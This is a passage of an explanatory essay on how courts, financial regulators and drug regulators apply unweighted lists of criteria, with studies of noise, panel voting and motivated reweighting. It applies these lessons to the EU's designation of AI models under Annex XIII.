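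These patterns have barely changed since 2005, but judges now apply the factors more mechanically. The share of opinions that stated which side each factor favoured rose from 59.5% before 2006 to 77% afterwards. The share that considered anything outside the four factors fell from 17% to 4.7%, even though the Supreme Court has said the list is not exclusive. The trademark lists similarly began as suggestions in a 1938 legal handbook and became a compulsory exercise.

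Stampeding was much less common in fair use cases, where judges regularly acknowledged that a factor went against their verdict. When they found a use transformative, the most common split was three factors for fair use and one against. The shorter list may help, since it has fewer minor factors to bring into line. Judges may also be more willing to concede a factor that hardly matters. They often dismiss the nature of the original work as unimportant, and its correlation with the verdict is only 0.35, compared with 0.85 for market effect.

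### Bail decisions in London

Bail research can compare decisions with facts about the case, whereas the trademark and copyright studies rely on judges' written explanations. When a case is adjourned, English magistrates may release the defendant, release them with conditions, or keep them in custody. Magistrates must by law consider matters such as the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's ties to the community and the strength of the evidence, but the law does not specify weights. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, investigated these choices in three studies, using magistrates' decisions to infer how they weigh information.

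Dhami's *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) compared two models of bail decisions in two London courts. The more complex one weighs and combines all the relevant information, as due process would seem to require. The simpler one, the matching heuristic, checks a few facts in order and stops at the first that points towards a restrictive decision. These might be whether the prosecution opposed bail, whether an earlier court had imposed conditions, and whether the police had. This is a disjunctive rule over a very short list, since a single yes is enough for a restrictive decision. If there is none, the defendant goes free without conditions.

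The simple model predicted decisions better in both courts. The facts in the model were mostly other people's decisions, and Dhami describes the magistrates as "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Those earlier decisions had no significant relationship to the characteristics of the case, so the magistrates may have been copying conclusions that did not reflect the criteria either. The prosecution could have examined the case carefully and known things that the researcher did not record, in which case following its decisions was more sensible than it appears.

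The European Commission could end up in a similar position with AI models. If it mostly followed its scientific panel's alerts, its seven criteria would predict designations only as well as they predicted those alerts.

Simple rules do not always outperform weighing models. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared the matching heuristic with weighing models on 639 traffic-court files. They tested each model on cases not used to build it, let the number of facts vary from model to model, and did not reproduce Dhami's result. Sentencing a driver is a different task from granting bail, so both findings may be right.

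### The judges' complaint and the replies

Some judges have long disliked these lists. In a 1990 case about Romania's state insurer, Frank Easterbrook, an appeals judge in Chicago, was reluctant to hand a trial judge a pile of considerations to "slice and dice to taste". He granted that relevant considerations are easy to name, but thought that courts should decide by rules rather than devise a new method for each case. Posner, who had rejected the seven salary factors in *Exacto Spring*, remarked in a 2002 copyright case that "more can be less, even in law". In 1958, a New York trial judge more bluntly attributed the finding in trademark cases to the judge's "visceral reactions". *Trademark Confusion Simplified* (Lim, 2023) warns that courts risk "law without order" if they apply such tests poorly.

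In Beebe's data, a judge's ratings of two factors predict the verdict very well, so the missing weights cause less uncertainty than the critics suggest. Judges seem to exercise much of their discretion when they rate the factors. In a dispute between the bicycle maker Trek and the maker of an exercise machine called the OrbiTrek, an appeals court noted that "OrbiTrek" had three times as many syllables as "Trek" and twice as many letters. The test does not specify how many extra syllables make a name different. A regulator who published weights for Annex XIII would face the same difficulty in rating the "quality" of a data set.

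The verdicts do not look arbitrary in other ways either. Beebe found no significant effect of a trademark judge's age, gender, experience or likely politics on the outcome. In fair use, appeals courts reversed 31% of the decisions they reviewed, which is ordinary for federal civil cases. Location may matter more: trademark plaintiffs won 64% of the time in the Ninth Circuit and 37% in the Second. Differences in the lists or in the plaintiffs may partly explain the gap, but win rates alone are not enough to separate the two.

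Critics of the studies can reply that judges write opinions to justify a verdict they have already reached and to avoid reversal. In most circuits, a trial judge who leaves out a factor risks having to redo the analysis, so judges must discuss even factors that played no part in their thinking. This objection is strong against any claim about how judges reason. It is weaker against the finding that the long lists add little, because if eight ratings are mostly for show and only two matter, the lists have failed to make judges explain their decisions.

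Published cases are also an unusual sample, because most disputes settle and those that reach a judge ought to be close. That makes the lopsided ratings more surprising, since close cases should have factors on both sides. But settlement can also hide the importance of a factor that usually ends disputes early. Consumer surveys may be an example. Judges discussed one in only 65 of Beebe's 331 opinions and accepted it in 34. *Update to Barton Beebe's empirical study of TM* (Tushnet, 2009) reports on a follow-up in which four Harvard law students examined 139 New York opinions. Judges accepted the plaintiff's survey in only six cases, and the plaintiff won all six. Surveys may rarely matter, or defendants may settle when they see a convincing one.

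Beebe defends the judges on the grounds that using a few factors is efficient. Psychologists in the "fast and frugal" school have found that a decision based on the single best clue can match or beat one that combines all the clues, especially when they overlap, though other experiments have challenged how often people decide this way. The trademark data contain no independent measure of how many consumers were confused, so they cannot show whether judges chose good clues, however accurately those clues predict the verdicts. Bad intent is a particular worry because it heavily influences verdicts but is only indirect evidence of what shoppers believe.

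Beebe would keep the lists but shorten them, ideally to three or four factors with the most important first. His proposed replacement still has five, and it puts intent last to limit its influence. *Trademark Confusion Revealed*, also by Lim, favours three: actual confusion, the similarity of the marks and how directly the companies compete.

### Applying the method to AI decisions

A comparable study of AI threshold decisions would have very little data so far. There are no known designations under Annex XIII, and OpenAI's four notable releases in the second half of 2026 produced only 12 ratings, all for closely related models. A regression with seven criteria estimates eight numbers, including the constant b₀, so with fewer than eight decisions, many different sets of weights would fit equally well. In practice, a researcher would want at least dozens of decisions.

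The format of some decisions also makes it hard to study how the criteria were weighed. Trademark judges rate each factor separately, whereas OpenAI's safety committee makes a single finding on all the evidence. The Commission could make its own decisions easier to study by publishing a rating on each criterion. It would have to do this for the models it considered but did not designate as well as for those it designated, because researchers need both outcomes to compare. Until there are enough real cases, researchers could ask officials to judge a few dozen invented models and infer the weights from their answers.

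## Why agencies and panels reach different answers from the same list

Weights inferred from past decisions help predict the next one only if the decision-makers keep roughly the same weights, and they often don't. An agency may interpret its criteria differently after an election, two officials may disagree about the same file, and a panel whose members hold fixed opinions may give either answer depending on whether it votes on each criterion or on the final decision.

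### One statute and four readings

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a committee of American financial regulators, chaired by the Treasury secretary. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress gave it the power to designate financial companies that are not banks, such as insurers, for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. FSOC may designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company, or the nature or scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

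The statute lists ten factors that FSOC must consider, including how much the company has borrowed, its ties to other large firms, its importance as a lender and how closely other agencies already regulate it. FSOC must also consider any other "risk-related" factors it deems appropriate. Congress gave none of these a weight and did not define a threat to financial stability. (Regulators pick out the most important global banks with a scored formula instead, which a later section describes.)

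In 2012, FSOC issued guidance that filled some of the gaps. It sorted the ten factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over the company's role) measured how much harm the company's distress would do. Debt, reliance on short-term funding and existing regulation measured how vulnerable the company was to distress. FSOC would find a threat only if the damage to the broader economy would be "significant".

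#### MetLife

In July 2013, FSOC told the insurer MetLife that it had reached the final stage of review. Over the next 14 months, staff met the company 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014, the members voted nine to one to designate it. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2014) identify the dissenter as Roy Woodall, who held the seat reserved for an insurance expert. Adam Hamm, a state insurance commissioner without a vote, also noted his opposition. The closed session lasted 74 minutes and covered two other subjects, so most of the weighing had presumably happened earlier, in the staff's analysis.

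By 2016 FSOC had designated four companies, and only MetLife had gone to court, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2016). A federal trial judge, Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, rescinded the designation as arbitrary. The judge did not find that FSOC had given any factor the wrong weight. Her objections were these:

- **Vulnerability.** FSOC had promised in 2012 to use three of its categories to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case it used all six to assess the effects of distress, and insisted that it had changed nothing.
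- **Size of the threat.** FSOC added up what other firms stood to lose without subtracting collateral, the assets that MetLife had pledged to them. It noted, for example, that holders of $30.6 billion in one kind of security "could sustain losses", but never estimated how large the losses would be or how they would damage the economy.
- **Cost.** FSOC refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

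The cost ruling is the most debatable, because cost is not among the ten factors and the catch-all covers only factors related to risk. Collyer reasoned that billions of dollars in regulatory costs might make MetLife more vulnerable, an argument FSOC had never answered. According to the encyclopedia entry *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, FSOC appealed, then settled in January 2018 under a new administration. No appeals court therefore decided whether the designation was lawful.

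In *Weyerhaeuser*, the water pollution case, judges left the EPA free to weigh its listed factors more or less as it liked. FSOC had similar freedom under its statute, but gave some of it up by publishing guidance that a judge could hold it to. Agencies therefore have an incentive to explain less in advance about how they will decide, because a fuller explanation gives companies more grounds to sue, even though companies need that explanation to know where they stand.

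#### Guidance that changes with the government

FSOC has since rewritten its guidance twice and proposed a third rewrite, while the ten factors have stayed the same:

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try regulating the risky activity before the company? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compare costs and benefits? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely distress is? | Collyer said yes, FSOC said no | Yes | No | Yes |
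| What counts as a threat? | "Significant" economic damage | "Severe" economic damage | Anything that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" economic damage |

The framework changes with the presidential administration. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the latest proposal as rescinding the Biden administration's framework and largely reinstating the first Trump administration's.

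FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed the three additional steps from 2019. It argued that waiting for other regulators to act would make FSOC too slow, that nobody can usefully estimate the benefits of preventing an unpredictable crisis, and that an official assessment of a company's chance of failing could start a run on that company. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) would bring back all three steps, on the grounds that other regulators know their industries better and that a designation should have to do more good than harm. Where FSOC could not put a number on the chance of distress, it would rely on historical examples and qualitative evidence.

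The 2026 proposal also treats obstacles to economic growth, including unduly burdensome regulation, as possible risks to financial stability. That consideration will usually count against designation. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) objects that the proposal would erode FSOC's authority over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms.

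These rewrites added or removed a step before designation, an extra criterion and a higher cut-off, but none gave weights to the ten factors. Two sets of members could therefore agree on every factor and still disagree on whether to designate a company. Suppose that a company's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, and that designation would halve the chance of collapse at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chance is 1% a year, designation prevents an expected $2.5 billion in annual losses and is worth the cost. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only $250 million and isn't worth it. Members who look only at the $500 billion would designate the company in both cases.

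Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), another law firm, reports that FSOC's members approved the proposal unanimously on 25 March, so the disagreement is between successive groups of members rather than within one. FSOC had hoped in 2023 to create a "durable process", but proposed replacing it less than two and a half years later.

No final version of the proposal appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance remains in force. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of FSOC's July meeting says that members heard a summary of the public comments and would keep working on the guidance. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the next meeting, does not mention the guidance.

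This rewriting has had little visible effect on companies. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that FSOC has designated no company in more than a decade, and that the last designated firms lost the label under the first Trump administration. FSOC's designation committee is supposed to meet every quarter. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors general, found that the committee did not meet once between December 2019 and July 2024, because FSOC had selected no company for it to consider. The easier 2023 standard applied for only the last six months of that period, but whether anyone opens a case still seems to have mattered more than the exact definition of a threat.

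The European Commission could shift its standard without amending Annex XIII, for instance by changing what it counts as an "equivalent" impact. Whether such a change is a fault depends on whether one thinks elections should affect how regulators apply the same criteria. FSOC announced its changes, gave reasons and invited comments, so they are changes of policy rather than noise, which is variation that nobody chose.

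### Different people with the same file

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend measuring noise with a *noise audit*, in which several of an organisation's staff judge the same cases separately. The audit measures only how far the judgments differ, so the organisation does not need to know the right answers. The method is therefore well suited to questions such as systemic risk, where the right answer may never be known.

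Kahneman and colleagues asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, so if one underwriter charged $9,500, another would typically charge about $16,700. Both figures would look reasonable on their own, and since customers normally get one quote from one underwriter, nobody at the company had noticed the differences.

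An older study included a yes-or-no question, whether to send an offender to prison. Kevin Clancy, John Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, gave 208 American federal judges short descriptions of 16 convicted offenders and asked for a sentence. The judges all chose prison in only three of the 16 cases. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Federal judges had no sentencing guidelines at the time, and a written summary contains less than a real trial, so this probably isn't a good estimate of noise in today's courts.

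Some judges were harsher than others across the board, which Kahneman and colleagues call *level noise*. The rest of the variation was *pattern noise*: a judge might be harsh on fraud and lenient on robbery, while a colleague was the reverse. The standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from the average, combine by their squares:

(total noise)² = (level noise)² + (pattern noise)²

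For the judges, each kind of noise came to about 2.4 years, for a total of about 3.4 years. Because each judge saw each case only once, the pattern noise also includes the effects of mood and time of day.

An unweighted list allows both kinds of noise. Officials with different private cut-offs produce level noise, while officials with different private weights produce pattern noise. Pattern noise is harder to spot. In the earlier example, model A was powerful but little used, and model C was weak but very popular. With weights of 0.4 each on compute and benchmarks and 0.1 each on reach and modalities, A scores 7.1 and C scores 3.9. An official who reversed those weights would give A 2.9 and C 8.1. With a cut-off of 5.5, each official designates one of the three models, so they look equally strict even though they disagree about two of the three. Comparing how often each official says yes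 would miss this disagreement, and comparing courts by how often plaintiffs win has the same flaw.

For a yes-or-no decision, noise is easiest to express as the chance that two officials disagree. If 70% of officials would say yes to a model, two picked at random will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A three-member panel that decides by majority vote without discussion would say yes 78% of the time, and two such panels would still disagree about 34% of the time.

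Real decisions can also differ widely. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared American immigration judges who heard asylum claims. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The judges heard different cases, whereas an audit would give them the same ones, but luck in how cases were assigned can hardly explain so wide a gap.

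The study that comes closest to testing an unweighted list concerns medical research grants. Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health at the time rated each application on five criteria, such as significance and innovation, and then gave an overall score, with no formula for combining the ratings. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications, with several reviewers for each. Two scores for the same application were no closer, on average, than two scores for different applications. The result exaggerates the problem somewhat, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding. Reviewers might well agree about hopeless applications, but regulators, too, need lists mainly for borderline cases.

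### Voting on the criteria or on the verdict

A panel can contradict itself even when every member reasons perfectly. Take the three officials from the start, in a system where designation requires both of two criteria:

| | First criterion met? | Second criterion met? | Designate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Official 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

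The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts with several judges, and it became known as the *doctrinal paradox*. If every combination of the officials' yes-or-no answers were equally likely, it would occur in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9%. If either criterion were enough for designation, a majority could favor designation even though neither criterion had majority support.

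In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a murder case in the US Supreme Court, one majority of the nine justices thought that the police had coerced a confession, and a different majority thought that its use at trial had not been harmless. Overturning the conviction required both findings, but only four justices agreed with both. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not think that the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's view that it was and voted to overturn. Had he followed his own view of the whole case, the conviction would have stood.

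Philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from members, treats all members alike, and decides each question, including the verdict, by applying the same rule to the members' answers to that question. The result resembles Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings rather than judgments.

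Voting on each criterion avoids the contradiction because the panel derives the verdict from those votes instead of voting on it separately. The panel can then publish reasons that a majority supports and that lead to its decision, which matters when a company appeals. But the panel may designate a model against the judgment of most of its members. Members also have a reason to misreport their judgments. Official 2, for example, opposes designation and can prevent it by falsely voting no on the first criterion.

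Voting on the verdict removes that temptation, since a member who opposes designation has no better option than to vote against it. But the panel may then have no reasons to give for its decision. In the table's example, it would have to explain why it did not designate a model that a majority found to meet each of the two requirements.

The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three officials judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time, independently:

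| The model in truth | Chance of a yes, voting by criterion | Chance of a yes, voting by verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both of two required criteria | 94% | 91% |
| Meets one of the two | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Meets all of five required criteria | 87% | 63% |
| Meets four of the five | 2.5% | 1.2% |

With five required criteria, a single official would correctly identify a qualifying model only 59% of the time, as in the earlier example. Having three officials vote on the verdict barely improves on that, because each still has a 41% chance of getting at least one criterion wrong. Having them vote on each criterion corrects mistakes before they affect the verdict, but produces about twice as many false alarms on models that narrowly fail to qualify. Voting by criterion therefore seems better if missing a dangerous model is much worse than investigating a safe one.

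Requiring a supermajority does not prevent the conflict. FSOC needs two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, to designate a company. On a panel of nine with the same two-thirds rule and three required criteria, three members might reject only the first criterion, three others only the second, and the remaining three only the third. Every criterion would pass with two-thirds of the votes, although no member thinks the company should be designated. FSOC avoids this by voting on the verdict. Its MetLife resolution also approved a single long statement of reasons, so members who agreed with the result for different reasons had to accept or reject the whole resolution.

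Unweighted lists make the choice harder, because a panel needs a rule for combining its votes on the criteria into a verdict. If a majority voted yes on four of Annex XIII's seven criteria and no on the other three, the panel would still have no verdict until its members agreed on a rule, and members who weigh the criteria differently might not agree.

If panel members could agree on fixed weights and numerical ratings, they could average instead of voting. Averaging their ratings on each criterion and then adding up the weighted averages gives the same result as averaging their individual totals. An extreme rating would then shift the result further than a single vote could.

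*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) suggests that judges facing the paradox should first vote openly on which method to use, which at least forces them to explain the choice. But by then everyone can work out which verdict each method produces, so a regulator would do better to choose its method before it has a case.

### Rating first and deciding last

Panels can do something about noise without agreeing on weights. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, proposed the *mediating assessments protocol* for large one-off choices such as whether to buy a company. A regulator could apply it to a designation roughly like this:

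1. Before looking at the case, choose a short list of assessments that overlap as little as possible. Annex XIII's parameters, data and compute might become one assessment of training scale.
2. Give each assessment to a different person or team, who rates it from the evidence without seeing the other ratings. Ratings should be comparative where possible, such as "in the top tenth of models released this year".
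3. Discuss the assessments one at a time in the panel. Members write down their own ratings before the discussion and revise them afterwards.
4. Only then discuss the verdict, with all the ratings on view. Members may use their intuition at this stage, and no formula binds them.

The order of the steps is meant to limit the *halo effect*, in which a strong impression on one point influences the judgment of everything else. The trademark judges Beebe studied may have shown something similar when they found bad intent and then rated every other factor in the plaintiff's favour. If different people rate the factors separately, an early finding on one is less likely to influence the others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes a single finding on all the evidence, could adopt the same order and still judge the evidence as a whole.

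The idea goes back to the mid-1950s, when Kahneman, then a young officer, redesigned the interview that the Israeli army used to assign recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression, which predicted almost nothing. Kahneman had them score six traits, such as sociability and responsibility, one at a time, using factual questions about the recruit's past. They then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. By Kahneman's account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old impressions had, though far from perfectly, and the overall score did just as well as the sum.

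Research on hiring supports the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues pooled decades of studies that compared interview ratings with later job performance. The average correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the better-rated of two candidates is the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one, both modest improvements on the 50% expected by chance.

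It is a stretch to apply these findings to designating AI models. Structured interviews also ask every candidate the same job-related questions and often define what each score means, so the gain may not come from separate ratings or from delaying the verdict. Employers can learn from thousands of hires which questions predict performance, but the Commission has no designations to learn from. There is little direct evidence for the full protocol, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate in their book with an invented company.

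The grant reviewers also rated separate criteria before giving an overall score, and they still disagreed. But each reviewer rated all five criteria alone, so an early impression could influence the later ratings, and the study measured their scores before any discussion. The protocol might have helped with both problems. It would not have given the reviewers a shared standard for what deserves a 2 or a 4, or for how much innovation can make up for a weak method.

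Separate ratings are also less independent than they look if every team relies on the same evidence. If a developer's benchmark report is wrong, the teams assessing capability, autonomy and tool use may all repeat the error. The protocol also would not have saved the MetLife designation. FSOC's members nearly all agreed, but they lost in court because they had not settled what "vulnerability" and "threat" meant in their own guidance. A panel has to settle its terms before anyone starts rating.

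## Choosing and reweighting criteria to reach a wanted answer

Officials who set the weights after seeing the case can stress whichever criteria favour the answer they want. An unweighted list makes this easy, because there are no published weights to compare with the ones they used.

Model A in the earlier example rated 9 on compute, 8 on benchmarks, 1 on reach and 2 on modalities. Its weighted average can be anything from 1 to 9, depending on the weights, so an official who chooses the weights can put it on either side of any cut-off in between. Even if the law limited each weight to between 15% and 35%, Model A could score anything from 3.6 to 6.4, and the official could still decide whether it passed a cut-off of 5.5. Reweighting can change a score only when the ratings are uneven, so Model B, which rated 5 on everything, scores 5 whatever the weights.

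The official may be sincere. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak (2004) asked people how attractive they found features of a job, such as the salary and the holidays, and how much each one mattered. They then gave the same people two job offers, each better on some features, and told them that one of the employers was in a particularly pleasant or unpleasant place. People's views of the other features shifted to fit the offer they now preferred, although an office's location is no reason to care more about holidays. The shift began before they had made a final choice. Beebe suspected trademark judges of this coherence-based reasoning, and people who reason this way sincerely believe that they are weighing the criteria.

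### Experiments on shifting criteria

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, tested whether people redefine what a job requires to suit a favoured candidate. Participants assessed applicants for police chief, some streetwise and others well educated, and the researchers varied which record belonged to a man and which to a woman. Participants rated education as more important when the man had it (about 8.3 on an 11-point scale) than when he didn't (7.1), although they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. Having a family also counted for more if the man had one.

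In a later experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had some participants commit to the importance of each criterion before learning the applicant's gender. Among these participants, the preference for men disappeared. This is the main experimental evidence for settling criteria in advance, and it suggests that shifting criteria helped cause the bias.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found a similar pattern in a choice between two criteria. Participants picked someone for a senior job at a construction company. Of the two strongest candidates, one had more education and the other more experience. A control group saw only initials:

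| Who had more education? | Chose the better-educated candidate | Ranked education above experience |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (initials only) | 76% | 48% |
| The man | 75% | 50% |
| The woman | 43% | 22% |

Any of these participants could have defended their choice, because education and experience are both good reasons to hire someone. The bias appears only when the groups are compared. A regulator's first designation has no comparison group, so outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the Commission had weighted the criteria in Annex XIII to reach the answer it wanted.

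Norton and colleagues ran six studies covering hiring and college admissions, gender and race, and preferences for people's own group and for other groups. They argue that this kind of reasoning lets people appear unbiased to themselves and to others. *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton, 2007) extended the work to jury selection. Students and lawyers played a prosecutor who could remove one of two potential jurors: a journalist who had written about police misconduct or an executive who distrusted statistics. When the journalist was Black, 77% removed him, compared with 53% when he was white. Few mentioned race, since there was a respectable reason to remove either juror.

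Vague criteria leave room for bias even if the law fixes their weights. Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, distinguished factors that people think they should consider from factors they want to consider but know they shouldn't. The improper factor has more influence when the proper one is vague, or "elastic". For example, an official who dislikes a developer has much more room to act on that dislike when judging the "quality" of a data set than when checking a parameter count.

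The evidence for these findings is weaker than its fame suggests. The original samples were small, and a much larger replication that Uhlmann helped to run does not appear to have reproduced the preference for the male police chief. *REVERSAL*, a post by one of the researchers involved, describes three large replications of a different well-known experiment, on hiring in science. The original found bias against women, but all three replications found bias against men. Hsee's experiments do not seem to have had a direct replication.

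These results cast more doubt on whom evaluators prefer, which may have changed since 2005, than on whether they bend criteria to suit a preference. But a replication that finds no preference for men can't show that committing to criteria in advance removes that preference. The claim that commitment works in hiring still rests largely on one experiment, which included no regulators.

### How American law classifies a drug

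The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, from Schedule I, the strictest, to Schedule V. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I. Before the Attorney General moves a drug, the statute requires consideration of eight factors:

1. its actual or relative potential for abuse
2. the scientific evidence of its effects on the body
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they do so now
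5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is
6. the risk to public health
7. how far it causes psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the schedules

Congress gave these factors no weights, and three of them concern abuse. As a second step, it required three findings to place a drug in Schedule I: a high potential for abuse, no "currently accepted medical use" in the United States, and no accepted safety under medical supervision. The Justice Department's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), a legal opinion for the Attorney General, says it is "unclear exactly how" the eight factors relate to these findings.

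Whether a drug has an accepted medical use matters more than anything else on either list. A drug with an accepted use cannot stay in Schedule I, however much people abuse it, and a drug without one cannot be moved out. Congress never defined accepted medical use, so whoever defined it could largely decide the case.

### The five-part test and the two-part test

The Attorney General normally leaves scheduling to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which wrote its own test. The 1989 version had eight parts, but a federal appeals court rejected three of them, including general availability and use by a substantial share of doctors, because a Schedule I drug could not logically satisfy them. In 1992 DEA cut the test to five parts and required any drug without federal approval as a medicine to meet all five. DEA found that marijuana met none of them, and the court upheld the decision in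 1994. DEA used the same test to refuse further petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016.

In October 2022, President Biden asked for a quick review of marijuana's status, having complained that the law treated it like heroin. The Department of Health and Human Services, which gives the scientific advice on scheduling, devised a new test during that review:

| | DEA's test (1992) | Health department's test (2023) |
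|---|---|---|
| Combination rule | All five parts | Both parts |
| Clinical evidence | Adequate safety studies, and well-controlled studies proving that the drug works | "Some credible scientific support" for at least one use |
| The product | Known and reproducible chemistry | No separate requirement |
| Medical opinion | Acceptance by qualified experts | Widespread experience among licensed practitioners in state programmes |
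| State regulators | No role | Must recognise the medical use |
| Access to evidence | Scientific evidence widely available | No separate requirement |
| Result for marijuana | Fails every part | Passes both |

For the first part, the department counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorized to recommend marijuana to over six million registered patients in 43 jurisdictions. For the second, it found credible support for using marijuana to treat pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea and vomiting.

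Each part also contains an unweighted list. In the second part, favourable published studies and support from expert organisations count for a drug, while safety problems, negative studies and opposition from expert organisations count against it. No professional medical organisation recommended marijuana, and one recommended against it, but the department still found enough support in the studies. That finding may well have been right, but because the list has no weights, the department could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

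The Justice Department concluded in April 2024 that DEA's approach was "impermissibly narrow" and that passing the health department's test was enough. It reasoned that "accepted" ordinarily means widely used or generally approved, so DEA had to look at what doctors do and what their regulators allow. Whether a medicine has federal approval is a separate question, because an application can fail for reasons unrelated to acceptance, such as missing patent information. DEA objected that the new test relied too much on the states, whose lawmaking is less rigorous than a federal agency's. The Justice Department replied that states are the main regulators of medicine, and that several have experts review the conditions for which doctors may recommend marijuana.

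### The outcome by late 2026

In May 2024, the Attorney General proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. As *reading tea leaves on marijuana* (2024) pointed out, the Attorney General signed the proposal instead of DEA's head, who would normally have done so. DEA then planned a hearing, but it never reached a result, and the next administration restarted the process.

On 23 April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced an order that immediately moved two groups of products to Schedule III: federally approved medicines containing marijuana, and marijuana covered by a state medical licence. The law firm Manatt's briefing, *DOJ Reclassifies Medical Marijuana, Launches Broader Rescheduling and Federal Registration Process*, notes that the department relied on its power to carry out treaties instead of ordinary rulemaking. Under that power the Attorney General can choose a schedule "without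 regard to" the usual findings, so neither test for medical use was legally necessary for these products.

All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, pending a hearing that ran from 29 June to 15 July. DEA's *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (2026) defends the test the agency had criticised two years earlier. It says opponents, including three states and the campaign group Smart Approaches to Marijuana, "improperly relied" on the five-part test, which was DEA's own test for three decades. DEA argues that the 2024 legal opinion binds it, so it may be defending the new test more out of obligation than because it changed its mind.

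NORML, which campaigns for legalisation, reports in *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) that in October the judge refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on a critical report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, but allowed further briefs. The auditor had found "gaps" in how the government evaluates drugs. Angell (2026) reports in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that DEA replied that these did not undermine its proposal. The judge's recommendation does not appear to be public as of early December.

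Under the April order, DEA has begun to approve more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). DEA also faces three legal challenges to its restrictions on these businesses (Angell, 2026, *DEA's Medical Marijuana Business Restrictions Under Rescheduling Are Now Facing A Third Lawsuit*).

### A correction or a route to a result

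People who see the new test as a correction can point out that Congress wrote "accepted", not "approved", in the statute, and that DEA's test left out most of what doctors were doing. The argument also predates the Biden review. Zorn's *Chevron Demise Vis-a-Vis Cannabis Rescheduling* recounts that Lester Grinspoon, a psychiatrist, argued in a 1987 case about MDMA that DEA should look to the medical community. The judges rejected DEA's reliance on federal approval but did not adopt Grinspoon's definition. Another court later upheld DEA's approach to marijuana, but under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned. That court found DEA's reading reasonable, which is a weaker endorsement than finding it correct.

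The facts had changed too. The evidence of medical acceptance was largely anecdotal in 1991, but 38 states have legalised medical marijuana since 1996, so even an official whose views had not changed could have reached a new answer. According to DEA, a government witness testified that officials have since used the two-part test for other drugs. Two administrations from opposing parties have supported the move to Schedule III, which makes it harder to dismiss as one president's project.

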